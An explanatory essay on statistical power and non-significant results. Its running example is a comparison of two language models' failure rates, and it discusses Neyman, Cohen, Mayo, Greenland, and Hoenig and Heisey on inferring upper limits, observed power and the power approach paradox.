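# What a well-powered non-significant result shows about a predicted effect size

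## Predicted effects, significance tests and power

A null, or non-significant, result does not reject the hypothesis that an effect is zero. Often someone has predicted a definite size for the effect. A theory may imply that a treatment raises test scores by at least five points, or a critic may claim that a new product breaks down more often than the old one by a stated margin. If a study large enough to detect the predicted effect gives a non-significant result, one might infer that the prediction was wrong. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Jacob Cohen each defended a version of this inference, and later critics built counterexamples to it.

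Suppose a critic predicts that a new language model fails at least 2.8 percentage points more often than the old one. An evaluator tests each model on 1,800 independent prompts, and both fail about 10% of the time. A standard significance test finds no significant difference. Does this result rule out the critic's prediction, and if so, how firmly?

### The difference and its standard error

The effect is the true difference in failure rate, which the evaluator would find by running both models on every prompt of the relevant kind. The evaluator observes only an estimate of it, the difference in one sample of prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide for people who design studies of social programmes, illustrates this with 100 studies of a single true effect, which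 would produce 100 different estimates. The critic's 2.8 points is a claim about the effect. It is the predicted minimum, meaning that the effect must be at least this large if the critic is right.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance gap between the estimate and the effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population of questions. On that assumption, a failure rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error that depends only on p and n:

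$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1800}} \approx 0.0071$$

That is about 0.7 of a percentage point for each model. For the difference between two independent samples, the squares add:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{0.0071^2 + 0.0071^2} \approx 0.010$$

So the difference has a standard error of about 1 point. The exact figure varies slightly with the failure rates (it would be nearer 1.06 if the new model failed 12.8% of the time), but using 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and changes nothing important.

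Whether the prompts are independent matters more. If many prompts concern the same passage of text, they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Comparing both models prompt by prompt on the same prompts usually shrinks the standard error, because models tend to agree on which questions are hard.

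### What a significance test does

Suppose the old model fails 171 of its prompts (9.5%) and the new one 189 (10.5%). The estimated increase is 1.0 percentage point, or one standard error.

The null hypothesis is usually that the effect is zero, but this is a convention. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a researcher can test any other effect size in the same way, including one that a critic has predicted. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from the tested value as the one observed, if that value is the true effect and all the other assumptions behind the calculation hold. For an estimate of 1.0 point and a null hypothesis of zero, the p-value is 0.32, so if the two models fail equally often, about a third of such samples will show a gap of a point or more in either direction.

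Greenland and colleagues count among "all the other assumptions" that nobody chose which analysis to report after seeing the results. A large p-value can come from a protocol violation as well as from a true null hypothesis.

The evaluator fixes a significance level, usually 5%, before looking at the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. With a standard error of 1 point, the evaluator rejects zero if the estimate is at least 1.96 points away from it, because 5% of the area under a normal curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre, half on each side. An estimate of 1.0 is therefore non-significant. This test is two-sided, so a new model that did much better than the old one would also produce a significant result. A one-sided test, which tests only for a deterioration, would have a cutoff of about 1.65 points.

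Such a procedure can reject zero when the true effect is zero (a false positive, or Type 1 error) or fail to reject zero when there is a real effect (a false negative, or Type 2 error). The textbook chapter *Error control* works through 200 imagined studies, half of them with no effect. At a 5% level, 5 of the 100 studies without an effect give false positives. If the other 100 each have an 80% chance of detecting their effect, 20 of them give false negatives.

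These percentages describe how often the procedure errs over many uses. Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced this approach, wanted rules that would seldom mislead in the long run, and did not expect a rule to show whether a particular hypothesis was true. According to Greenland and colleagues, someone who accepts the null hypothesis after a test with a 10% false-negative rate is certainly mistaken if there is an effect and certainly correct if there is none, so the 10% is not the chance that this person is mistaken.

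Two further tools use the estimate itself, not just whether it was significant. A 95% confidence interval contains all the effect sizes that a two-sided 5% test would not reject. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.96 to 2.96 points, so it includes both zero and 2.8. The 95% is again a long-run figure, meaning that if the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect.

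The likelihood ratio compares two named effect sizes by asking how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. With a normal curve and a standard error of 1 point, an estimate of 1.0 gives, for zero against 2.8,

$$\frac{e^{-(1.0-0)^2/2}}{e^{-(1.0-2.8)^2/2}} = e^{1.12} \approx 3.1$$

The data are about three times more probable if the models are equally good than if the new one is exactly 2.8 points worse. This ratio depends on which effect size is compared with zero. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives an invented example about hormone levels in captive finches, in which the same observed difference is 1.35 times more probable under zero effect than under an effect of 1 unit, and about 11 times more probable than under an effect of 2.3 units.

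### Power and the size of the effect

Power is the probability that the test gives a significant result if the effect has a stated size. It is a property of the test's design, so the evaluator can calculate it before sending any prompts.

If the new model really is 2.8 points worse, the estimates from repeated samples form a bell curve centred on 2.8 with a standard error of 1. The result is significant when the estimate passes 1.96, which lies 0.84 of a standard error below the centre of that curve. A normal curve has 80% of its area above such a point:

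$$\text{Power at } 2.8 = P\left(Z > \frac{1.96 - 2.8}{1}\right) = P(Z > -0.84) \approx 0.80$$

Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The test could also be significant in the wrong direction, with an estimate below −1.96, but at this effect size that happens in about one in a million samples. The critic predicted a difference of *at least* 2.8 points, and power rises with the effect size, so the test has at least 80% power if the critic is right.

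Power falls quickly below that range. With the same 1,800 prompts per model, an effect of exactly 1.96 points would reach significance only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below the cutoff. More prompts increase power by reducing the standard error, which halves when the sample quadruples.

| True difference (points) | 450 prompts per model (standard error 2) | 1,800 prompts per model (standard error 1) | 7,200 prompts per model (standard error 0.5) |
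|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every significant result is a false positive) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 1.4 | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| 2.8 | 29% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 4.0 | 52% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Each entry is the probability of a significant result in a two-sided 5% test. Saying that a study "has 80% power" is incomplete without an effect size. The evaluator's study, for example, has 80% power for a difference of 2.8 points and 17% power for a difference of 1 point. The same holds for stricter tests. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, plan an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain with a 1% significance level and 90% power for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes 332 patients per group. If the true effect were that size, the trial would give a non-significant result 10% of the time, and it would do so more often if the effect were smaller.

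Designers frequently run the calculation backwards. They fix the sample and the error rates, then solve for the effect that the study would detect with 80% probability. This is the minimum detectable effect, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a statement of the experiment's resolution. For a two-sided 5% test it comes to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. (MDRC prints 2.83; the normal approximation gives 2.80.) The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* writes the rule for two groups as

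$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = 2.8 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}$$

Here σ stands for the standard deviation of the outcome, and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two groups. A pass-or-fail outcome with a 10% failure rate has a σ of 0.3, and with 1,800 prompts in each group the formula returns 0.028, the critic's 2.8 points. Solved for the sample size instead, the same relation gives

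$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.09}{0.028^2} = 1800$$

prompts per model. The effect appears squared in the denominator, which is why small effects are so expensive to study: half the effect takes four times the prompts.

An estimate smaller than the "minimum detectable effect" can still be significant, though the name suggests otherwise. The cutoff for significance is 1.96 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate of 2.2 points would therefore be significant in the evaluator's study. MDRC gives the rule of thumb that any estimate at least 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect will be significant.

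Recent AI studies show that a test can miss sizeable effects. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measures how often computer-using AI agents disclose information they should keep private. At 80% power, it puts the minimum detectable difference in leakage rate at 11.7 percentage points with a sample of 117 and 17.2 with a sample of 50. At 95% power, those figures rise to 14.8 and 21.4. Small differences are also hard to detect when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. Rare failures produce less noise, but the difference to be detected is only half a percentage point. None of the eight test suites the paper examines is large enough.

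### Three conclusions from one non-significant result

An evaluator who reports "no significant difference" may have any of these in mind:

- The effect is zero: the two models fail equally often.
- The effect is below the predicted minimum: the new model may well be worse, but by less than 2.8 points.
- The data are inconclusive: they are compatible with no difference and also with the difference that the critic predicted.

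The critic is wrong whether the effect is zero or 1.5 points, so refuting the prediction does not require showing that the models are the same. That helps, because according to Harms and Lakens, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. An exact tie between two different language models would also be a strange coincidence.

We cannot distinguish among the three from non-significance alone. It shows only that the estimate lay within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is true of many different estimates. If the evaluator had observed a difference of 0.2 points, the 95% interval would run from −1.76 to 2.16 and exclude the predicted 2.8. The observed difference of 1.0 is also non-significant, but its interval reaches 2.96 and includes 2.8. With only 450 prompts per model, even an estimate of 0.2 would have an interval from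 about −3.7 to 4.1, wide enough to include almost any effect the critic might have predicted. Distinguishing a negligible effect from an inconclusive result requires further analysis, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data reject every effect beyond a chosen margin.

Some authors acknowledge when a non-significant result is inconclusive. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift between language models in stored memories, compared two versions of its method on 172 cases and found a non-significant difference of 0.009 on its drift score. Its minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, more than three times as large. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish no effect from one too small for the study to detect, and estimates that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take a sample 10 to 15 times as large.

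This candour is unusual, at least in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. The first estimate counts softer wording, such as saying that two groups "were similar", as a misreading. Counting only articles that plainly denied an effect in the population, the estimate is 54% to 62%. They could not establish whether the misreading is becoming less common, because the differences between years were not significant.

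The title of a paper by Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is the standard warning against treating a non-significant result as evidence against an effect. *Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends significance tests, explains that the warning is needed because a test may have little chance of a significant result even when a meaningful effect exists. But the evaluator's test had a good chance of detecting the effect the critic named. If the new model really were 2.8 points worse, four out of five studies of this design would have given a significant result, but the evaluator's study did not.

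## Does high power let a non-significant result rule out the prediction?

The case against the critic has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the new model failed at least 2.8 points more often than the old one, the test would probably have come out significant.
2. The test did not come out significant.
3. So the difference is probably smaller than 2.8 points.

The word "probably" keeps this argument from having the valid form "if A then B; not B; therefore not A", so it can fail. For example, people who buy a lottery ticket probably do not win, but if Maria has won, concluding that she probably did not buy a ticket would be absurd, because nobody wins without one. An outcome that a hypothesis makes improbable counts against that hypothesis only if some rival hypothesis makes the outcome more probable.

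The evaluator does have such a rival, the hypothesis that the models are equally good. A non-significant result is 4.75 times as probable under that hypothesis (95%) as it is if the new model is exactly 2.8 points worse (20%). But someone who knows only that the result was non-significant can barely tell 2.8 from nearby values such as 2.7, which gives a non-significant result 23% of the time.

### Neyman's and Cohen's versions

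Neyman defended a form of this argument in "The Problem of Inductive Inference" (1955), a reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He described a test that had failed to reject a null hypothesis on a small set of observations. He thought this did not confirm the hypothesis, because with so few observations the test had almost no chance of detecting a departure from the null. It was "a little rash", he wrote, to trust a hypothesis just because a test had failed to reject it. If the test's power had been above 0.95, the situation would have been "radically different". The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the passage at length in *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results* (2026).

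Neyman made the condition stricter in a neglected 1957 paper that Mayo and Spanos (2006) brought back to attention in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*. If the test had at least a 95% chance of detecting an appreciable error in the null hypothesis, "then and only then" would a decision in favour of the null be as justifiable as a rejection. The comparison makes sense because a 95% chance of detecting the error leaves a 5% chance of missing it, the same risk that researchers usually accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

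Jacob Cohen, who revived the concept of power in psychology, turned the argument into a procedure in the 1988 edition of his textbook. The researcher names a negligible effect size, then chooses a sample large enough to give high power for an effect of that size. If the result is non-significant, the researcher may conclude that the effect is no larger than that. Cohen called the conclusion that there is no effect at all "always strictly invalid". He described the permitted conclusion as "significant at the β level", where β is the type II error rate, or one minus the power.

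This reasoning doesn't require the chosen size to be negligible, so we can use the critic's 2.8 points. The evaluator's test has 80% power to detect an effect of that size, so β is 20%.

Mayo shows where this figure comes from in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, a blog post that replies to an article of the same name. Swap the two hypotheses. The claim under test is now "the difference is at least 2.8 points", and the evaluator rejects it whenever the estimate falls below the old cutoff of 1.96. If the true difference is exactly 2.8, this happens with probability

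$$P(\text{estimate} < 1.96) = P\left(Z < \frac{1.96 - 2.8}{1}\right) = P(Z < -0.84) \approx 0.20$$

and if the true difference is larger, it happens less often. An evaluator who treats every non-significant result as a refutation of the critic is therefore running an ordinary one-sided test of the critic's claim, at a 20% significance level.

That is a lax standard. Few readers would believe in a new effect established at the 20% level, and the critic can reasonably ask that the prediction get the same protection as the null hypothesis. Neyman's 95% power provides it, but the predicted effect must then be 1.96 + 1.64 = 3.6 standard errors rather than 2.8, so the evaluator would need about 2,980 prompts per model instead of 1,800. With 1,800, a non-significant result would refute at the 5% level only a predicted difference of 3.6 points or more.

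### What "probably" refers to

The 20% attached to the evaluator's conclusion is a long-run error rate, not the chance that the critic is right. The share of non-significant results that come from correct predictions is a different quantity, and it depends on how plausible the predictions were to begin with. Mayo and Spanos argue that error probabilities describe how well a test has probed a claim, and that they do not supply degrees of confirmation and were not designed to.

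Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, in *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, adapt an example with urns that shows how far apart the two quantities can be. A company makes two types of urn, each holding 100 balls:

| Urn | Ruby | Scarlet | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type R | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Type B | 1 | 0 | 99 |

Suppose someone tests the hypothesis that an urn is type R by drawing one ball and rejecting the hypothesis if the ball is black. If the urn is type B, the test rejects 99% of the time, so it has 99% power. If the ball is ruby, the test does not reject type R. But a ruby ball is no evidence about which urn we have, because each urn contains exactly one. The argument from power would wrongly lead us to conclude that the urn is probably not type B, since a type B urn would almost certainly have produced a rejection.

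The 99% correctly describes the procedure. Most draws that fail to reject type R are scarlet, and a scarlet ball proves that the urn is type R. A ruby ball, which is rare, also fails to reject type R but doesn't provide the same evidence. The rule treats the two colours alike, so anyone who has seen the ball can draw a more accurate conclusion than the rule gives.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, accuse Cohen of confusing a test's error rate with the probability that a hypothesis is true. They quote his remark that "proof" by statistical induction is probabilistic, and object that classical statistics cannot assign a probability to the true value of an effect. They are right about classical statistics, but it is less clear that Cohen made the mistake, since "significant at the β level" could simply refer to the error rate of the test with the hypotheses swapped. Their better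 complaint is that Cohen fixes β when he plans the study and does not revise it when the data arrive, so his error rate is the same for every non-significant estimate.

### Non-significant results that favour the prediction

Suppose the evaluator had observed a difference of 1.9 points. The p-value for zero is 0.057, so the result is non-significant, and the test still had 80% power at 2.8. But 1.9 is much closer to 2.8 than to zero:

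$$\frac{e^{-(1.9-2.8)^2/2}}{e^{-(1.9-0)^2/2}} = e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$$

The observed difference is four times more probable if the critic's figure is exactly right than if the models are equally good, so it supports the critic's prediction over "no difference."

Greenland (2012) makes the point with an imaginary drug trial in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, the article Mayo was replying to. In the trial, 1,000 patients take the new treatment, 1,000 take a placebo, and nobody drops out or breaks the protocol, so no other problems complicate the result. The treatment group has 48 adverse events and the placebo group has 32. The question is whether the treatment doubles the risk, as someone might have predicted, or makes no difference.

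The estimated relative risk is 48/32 = 1.5. Greenland works with its logarithm, which behaves approximately like a normal variable with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{48} + \frac{1}{32} - \frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.224$$

No effect corresponds to ln 1 = 0, the estimate to ln 1.5 = 0.405, and a doubled risk to ln 2 = 0.693. The estimate is 1.81 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.07. A doubled risk is 3.10 standard errors above zero, which gives the trial a power of about 87% to detect it. So we have high power and a non-significant result. Yet the estimate is only 1.29 standard errors short of a doubled risk, and the likelihood ratio comes out at

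$$e^{(1.812^2 - 1.285^2)/2} \approx 2.3$$

in favour of doubling. The p-value for a doubled risk is 0.20, about three times the p-value for no effect. Every standard measure that uses the estimate puts the data closer to the prediction than to the null hypothesis.

Hoenig and Heisey give an example with even higher power. A large sample has a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The cutoff for a two-sided 5% test is 2.01, so the result just misses significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The power to detect a true mean of 4 is 0.974. By the argument from power, a true mean of 4 is unlikely, but 4 lies inside the interval, so the data do not reject it. Hoenig and Heisey conclude that the power calculation contradicts the standard theory of tests.

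The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Power of 0.974 means an error rate of 2.6% for the claim that the mean is below 4, whereas a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. The value 4 falls between these two cutoffs, so we may reject a mean of 4 or more if we accept a 2.6% error rate, but not if we require 2.5%. A more serious problem is that the observed mean of 2 is exactly halfway between 0 and 4. The data are therefore equally probable under both, and this non-significant result gives no reason to prefer 0 to 4, even with 97% power.

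In all three cases, an estimate is closer to the predicted effect than to zero once it passes the halfway mark, and it remains non-significant until it reaches 1.96 standard errors. For the critic's 2.8 points, the halfway mark is 1.4, so every estimate between 1.4 and 1.96 is both non-significant and more probable under the prediction than under zero. If the true difference is exactly 2.8 points, 12% of all estimates fall in that range, and they make up 60% of the non-significant results. Such estimates can occur unless the predicted effect is at least 3.92 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to 97.5% power. Greenland's doubled risk is well short of that threshold, and Hoenig and Heisey's example is almost exactly at it.

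Mayo accepts Greenland's arithmetic but denies that it undermines power analysis. In her version of his case, a test has a null value of 12, a cutoff of 12.4, and 84% power to detect a true mean of 12.6. The observed mean is 12.35, which is not significant but is closer to 12.6 than to 12. She replies that power analysis supports the conclusion that the true mean is below 12.6, not that it is 12, and the observed mean is below 12.6. She thinks Greenland is criticizing a misuse, in which people take a non-significant increase in risk as evidence that the risk is negligible or non-existent.

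This reply works for the claim that matters here. The critic predicted a difference of at least 2.8 points, and an estimate of 1.9 is weak evidence that the difference is smaller. If the true difference were 2.8, an estimate of 1.9 or lower would turn up 18% of the time. The evaluator can report that the result counts slightly against the prediction and somewhat more against the models being equally good. Both can be true because a difference of 1.9 fits the result better than either 2.8 or zero.

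Mayo reads Cohen more generously than his text allows, though. After saying that the effect is no more than the chosen size, Cohen adds that the researcher can accept the null hypothesis "in preference to" the hypothesis that the effect equals that size, with risk β. This is true as a description of how often the rule goes wrong. But Cohen's wording does little to prevent readers from taking it as a comparison of the evidence for the two hypotheses, a reading that Greenland's counterexample refutes.

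### Power for an effect that nobody predicted

Greenland also describes a real case in which the problem was the effect size. He was a statistical expert for the plaintiffs in litigation over whether gabapentin, an anti-epileptic drug, raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. The evidence included pooled randomized trials with 2,903 patients on the drug and 2,029 on placebo. A defence expert wrote that these trials had 80% power to detect an effect if the drug multiplied the risk by 3.18, and would "consistently" have detected a tripled risk.

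Greenland found two problems with the power calculation. First, it assumed that 0.22% of untreated patients would have an event, a rate that came from 199 trials of all kinds of anti-epileptic drugs. In the gabapentin trials, only one of 2,029 placebo patients had an event, a rate of about 0.05%. Second, it assumed that the drug multiplied the risk by 3.18, which nobody on the plaintiffs' side had claimed. The expert had apparently worked backwards from 80% power to the effect size that would produce it. For a doubled risk, which Greenland considered more relevant to the legal question, the power was under 25% with the expert's base rate and under 10% with the rate in the gabapentin trials.

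| Assumed rate without the drug | Relative risk | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (all anti-epileptic trials) | 3.18 | 80% |
| 0.22% (all anti-epileptic trials) | 2 | under 25% |
| 0.05% (gabapentin trials only) | 2 | under 10% |

The trials recorded three events in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from about 0.15 to 8.8, so they provided almost no information about the question. Yet the statement about 80% power, taken alone, sounds like strong evidence of safety.

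Every test has high power for a large enough effect. A non-significant result therefore always counts against some possible prediction, and the evaluator has to show that the critic actually made that prediction. Greenland thinks this freedom to choose is a reason to stop using power in data analysis altogether. He points out that convention fixes the null hypothesis for a p-value and the 95% level for a confidence interval, but not the effect size or the base rate for a power calculation. His objection is weaker when the critic named an effect size before the study, as in the running example, because the evaluator no longer chooses it. The evaluator still chooses the base rate, and one who plans with a 10% failure rate should check that the old model does fail about 10% of the time.

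### The power approach paradox

Hoenig and Heisey's central objection concerns comparisons between studies. Imagine that two evaluators test the same pair of models. One uses 1,800 prompts per model and the other 7,200, and both observe a difference of 0.9 points. Both results are non-significant:

| | 1,800 prompts per model | 7,200 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.0 | 0.5 |
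| Power at 2.8 points | 80% | over 99.9% |
| p-value for zero | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.06 to 2.86 | −0.08 to 1.88 |

Someone who judges by power will say that the larger study is better evidence for "no difference", because it was more likely to detect one and still did not. But the larger study also came much closer to rejecting zero, so someone who judges by p-values will consider it weaker evidence. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. They think it is fatal to the power approach because it reverses standard theory's ranking of the two studies.

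The intervals show that the larger study is stronger evidence both that the difference is below 2.8 points and that it is above zero. Power therefore ranks the studies correctly as evidence against the critic's prediction, and p-values rank them correctly as evidence against the null hypothesis. The paradox arises only if we treat "below 2.8" and "zero" as the same conclusion. Mayo replied to Greenland with the same distinction, and the reply succeeds in both cases.

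But limiting the conclusion to an upper limit does not make power a good way to rank completed studies. Suppose one evaluator tests 1,800 prompts per model and observes no difference, while another tests 3,200 and observes a difference of 1.4 points. The larger study has a standard error of 0.75 points, so its result is also non-significant, and its power to detect a 2.8-point difference is 96%, high enough to meet Neyman's standard. Yet the smaller study, despite its lower power, gives much stronger evidence against the critic's prediction of 2.8 points. Its data are 50 times more probable if the true difference is zero than if it is 2.8 points, whereas the larger study's data are equally probable in both cases. Mayo would agree, since she calls power "too coarse" and replaces it with severity, a measure that uses the observed estimate.

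*Statistical Power and P-values* (Rochefort-Maranda, 2017) describes a different response, which the philosopher Edouard Machery gave in "Power and Negative Results" (2012). Machery treats power as part of a decision rule, under which a researcher accepts the null hypothesis after a negative result if and only if the power was above some threshold. In his view, power does not measure the strength of the evidence, and neither does the p-value, which is used only to decide whether to reject the null. If neither measures evidence, they cannot give conflicting answers about which study has more of it, so the paradox does not arise.

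A rule of this kind can be sensible. A company that must decide every week whether to ship a new model may care mainly about how often its rule approves a worse one. But the critic wants to know whether this study refutes this prediction, and Machery avoids the paradox that question produced by giving up on the question. His rule gives the same answer for an observed difference of 0.2 as for one of 1.9, and it also accepts type R after a ruby ball.

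Rochefort-Maranda tries to keep both power and the p-value as measures of evidence by separating the quality of a test from the support its outcome gives. He compares power to the reliability of an instrument that measures blood alcohol, and the p-value to its reading. In his example, a driver's reflexes are more likely to be dangerously impaired once blood alcohol is above 0.05. A police officer gets a reading of 0.052 from a reliable instrument and 0.07 from an unreliable one. The first reading is more credible, but the second gives more support to the claim that the driver is dangerously impaired. These statements conflict only if we use "stronger evidence" for both credibility and degree of support.

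To measure the quality of a test with a non-significant result, he divides the probability of such a result if the null hypothesis is true by its probability if the alternative is true:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\text{power}} = \frac{0.95}{0.20} = 4.75$$

with α standing for the significance level. This is the same figure of 4.75 that the evaluator's test gives for zero against 2.8. It is an average over all the results that count as non-significant. An estimate of 0.2 is 29 times more probable under zero than under 2.8, while an estimate of 1.9 is four times more probable under 2.8 than under zero.

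The distinction is real and explains why the two rankings can coexist, but it gives the evaluator no reason to add power to the evidence from the estimate. The officer who knows how much each instrument's readings vary can calculate how probable the reading would be at any true level of alcohol, and that calculation already takes reliability into account. Likewise, the likelihood ratio for an observed difference of 1.9 already includes the standard error, which determined the power. Rochefort-Maranda's 4.75 is the right figure for a reader who knows only that the result was non-significant, but a reader who also knows the estimate should use the likelihood ratio for that estimate instead.

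### Larger studies must show smaller differences

Hoenig and Heisey also raise an objection that does not depend on comparing measures of evidence. Suppose the evaluator adopts the power approach as a formal rule and declares the critic refuted whenever the test has at least 80% power at 2.8 points and the result is non-significant. Under this rule, the more precisely the evaluator measures the difference, the smaller it must be to refute the critic. The observed difference must be below 1.96 points with 1,800 prompts per model, below 0.98 with 7,200, and below 0.49 with 28,800.

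This rule perversely treats an observed difference of 1.0 point as refuting the critic in the study with 1,800 prompts, where it is non-significant, but not in the study with 7,200 prompts, where it is significant. Yet the larger study's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98, well below 2.8, whereas the smaller study's interval reaches 2.96 and includes 2.8. An evaluator who wanted to refute the critic under this rule would have a reason to stop collecting data as soon as the power reached 80%. Hoenig and Heisey remark that better measurement should make it easier to show that an effect is small.

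This is a decisive criticism of the rule, which should not require a non-significant result. If the true difference is 0.5 points, the critic is wrong, but a large enough study will almost always give a significant result, so the rule can almost never be used to show this. Equivalence tests avoid the problem because they do not require a non-significant result.

The objection is compatible with Mayo's weaker claim that high power is sufficient but not necessary for inferring an upper limit. The evaluator with 7,200 prompts and a significant difference of 1.0 can still refute the critic by other means. When the result is non-significant, Cohen's error rate for the conclusion is still correct. Someone who follows the rule will miss many refutations that the data would support, but will make false refutations at a rate no higher than β.

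### Observed power

So far, "power" has meant power to detect the effect that the critic predicted. After a non-significant result, many researchers have instead calculated observed power, which is the probability that the test would detect the effect if its true size equaled the observed estimate. Hoenig and Heisey noted in 2001 that common statistical software such as SPSS reported observed power automatically. They also listed 19 journals that had published recommendations to calculate observed power or another form of power after an experiment. At least two of those journals had a policy of asking authors for such calculations.

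The idea behind it is that if observed power is high, a non-significant result is evidence that there is no effect, and if it is low, the study was simply too weak. For the evaluator's test, the calculation runs as follows. Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error, and take z as positive. Ignoring the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction,

$$p = 2 \times P(Z > z), \qquad \text{observed power} \approx P(Z > 1.96 - z)$$

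The p-value and the observed power both depend only on z. Anyone who knows the p-value can therefore calculate the observed power, so the observed power adds no information. For example, when the p-value is exactly 0.05, z is 1.96 and the observed power is one half.

| Observed difference (points) | p-value for zero | Observed power | Likelihood ratio between zero and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 5% | 29 to 1 for zero |
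| 1.0 | 0.32 | 17% | 3 to 1 for zero |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 29% | even |
| 1.9 | 0.06 | 48% | 4 to 1 for 2.8 |

All four rows come from a study with 80% power at 2.8 points, but the observed power is below 50% in each. For a test of this kind, observed power is always below 50% when the result is non-significant, so the method can never be applied to a non-significant result with high observed power. (Hoenig and Heisey note that unusual tests with skewed distributions can produce exceptions.) An evaluator who relied on observed power would dismiss every non-significant result as the product of a weak study.

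Worse, the method gets the evidence backwards. Observed power is highest for a difference of 1.9, the row with the strongest evidence against zero, and lowest for 0.2, the row with the strongest evidence for it. This is the original form of the power approach paradox, and Mayo's reply doesn't help here because there is no separate prediction for the conclusion to be about. Greenland adds that a phrase such as "no significant difference (p = 0.10) despite high power" makes one piece of information look like two. In his own trial, observed power is about 45%, while power for the doubled risk is more than 85%.

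Schimmack (2026), in *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations*, defends some power calculations on completed studies, but he concedes the point that we cannot tell from observed power whether a single non-significant result reflects a true null hypothesis or a weak test. He rejects the broader idea that power becomes meaningless once the data are in. Greenland had compared calculating power after a study to giving odds on a horse race after seeing the outcome. Schimmack answers that seeing an outcome does not change how probable it was, just as winning a lottery is still luck after the draw. An exact repetition of a completed study would have the same power as the original, so it is odd to allow the calculation for the repetition and forbid it for the original.

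He is right, and the argument from power depends on this. The evaluator's test had 80% power to detect a 2.8-point effect before anyone sent a prompt, and it had the same power afterwards. Observed power is unreliable because it uses the estimated effect size, which can be imprecise. Schimmack gives the example of a study of 126 people with an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That estimate gives a power of 65%, but the two ends of its 95% confidence interval give 6% and 99%.

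He thinks power based on estimates is informative in two situations. The first is a very strong result. If an estimate is 6 standard errors from zero, even the lower end of its confidence interval is about 4 standard errors away, which implies 98% power, so an exact repetition would almost certainly be significant too. The second is a collection of studies. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, all five would be significant only about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). A literature in which more than 90% of studies are significant, though their estimates imply much lower power, is probably missing some non-significant results. Both uses concern significant results, and neither helps an evaluator who has a single non-significant one.

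### What survives the objections

A non-significant result can still support an upper limit on the effect size, with an error rate that depends on the test's power. If the test has 80% power at the predicted minimum, the evaluator may reject the prediction when the result is non-significant, and this rule will wrongly reject correct predictions at most 20% of the time. With 95% power, the figure is 5%. None of the counterexamples shows these error rates to be wrong. Greenland's trial and the difference of 1.9 points show that a result that leads to rejection can still favour the prediction over zero, so the evaluator can't go on to conclude that there is no effect.

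The limit is also cautious. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, a one-sided 5% test gives an observed mean of 1.4 with a standard error of 1. The test has 95% power to detect a true mean of 3.29, so the upper limit based on power is 3.29. The one-sided 95% confidence bound, which is calculated from the observed mean, is 3.04. After a non-significant result, the limit based on power is never lower than the confidence bound, because it is in effect calculated as if the estimate had only just missed significance. Mayo and Spanos describe such a result as the worst case among all those that fail to reject the null hypothesis.

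That makes the argument useful mainly to readers who do not have the estimate. Neyman had this situation in mind when he wrote of interpreting an experiment "planned and performed by someone else". If an article reports only that a difference was non-significant, and a reader can work out the power from the sample size, Cohen's conclusion is about the best the reader can do. A reader who has the estimate has no reason to assume the worst case.

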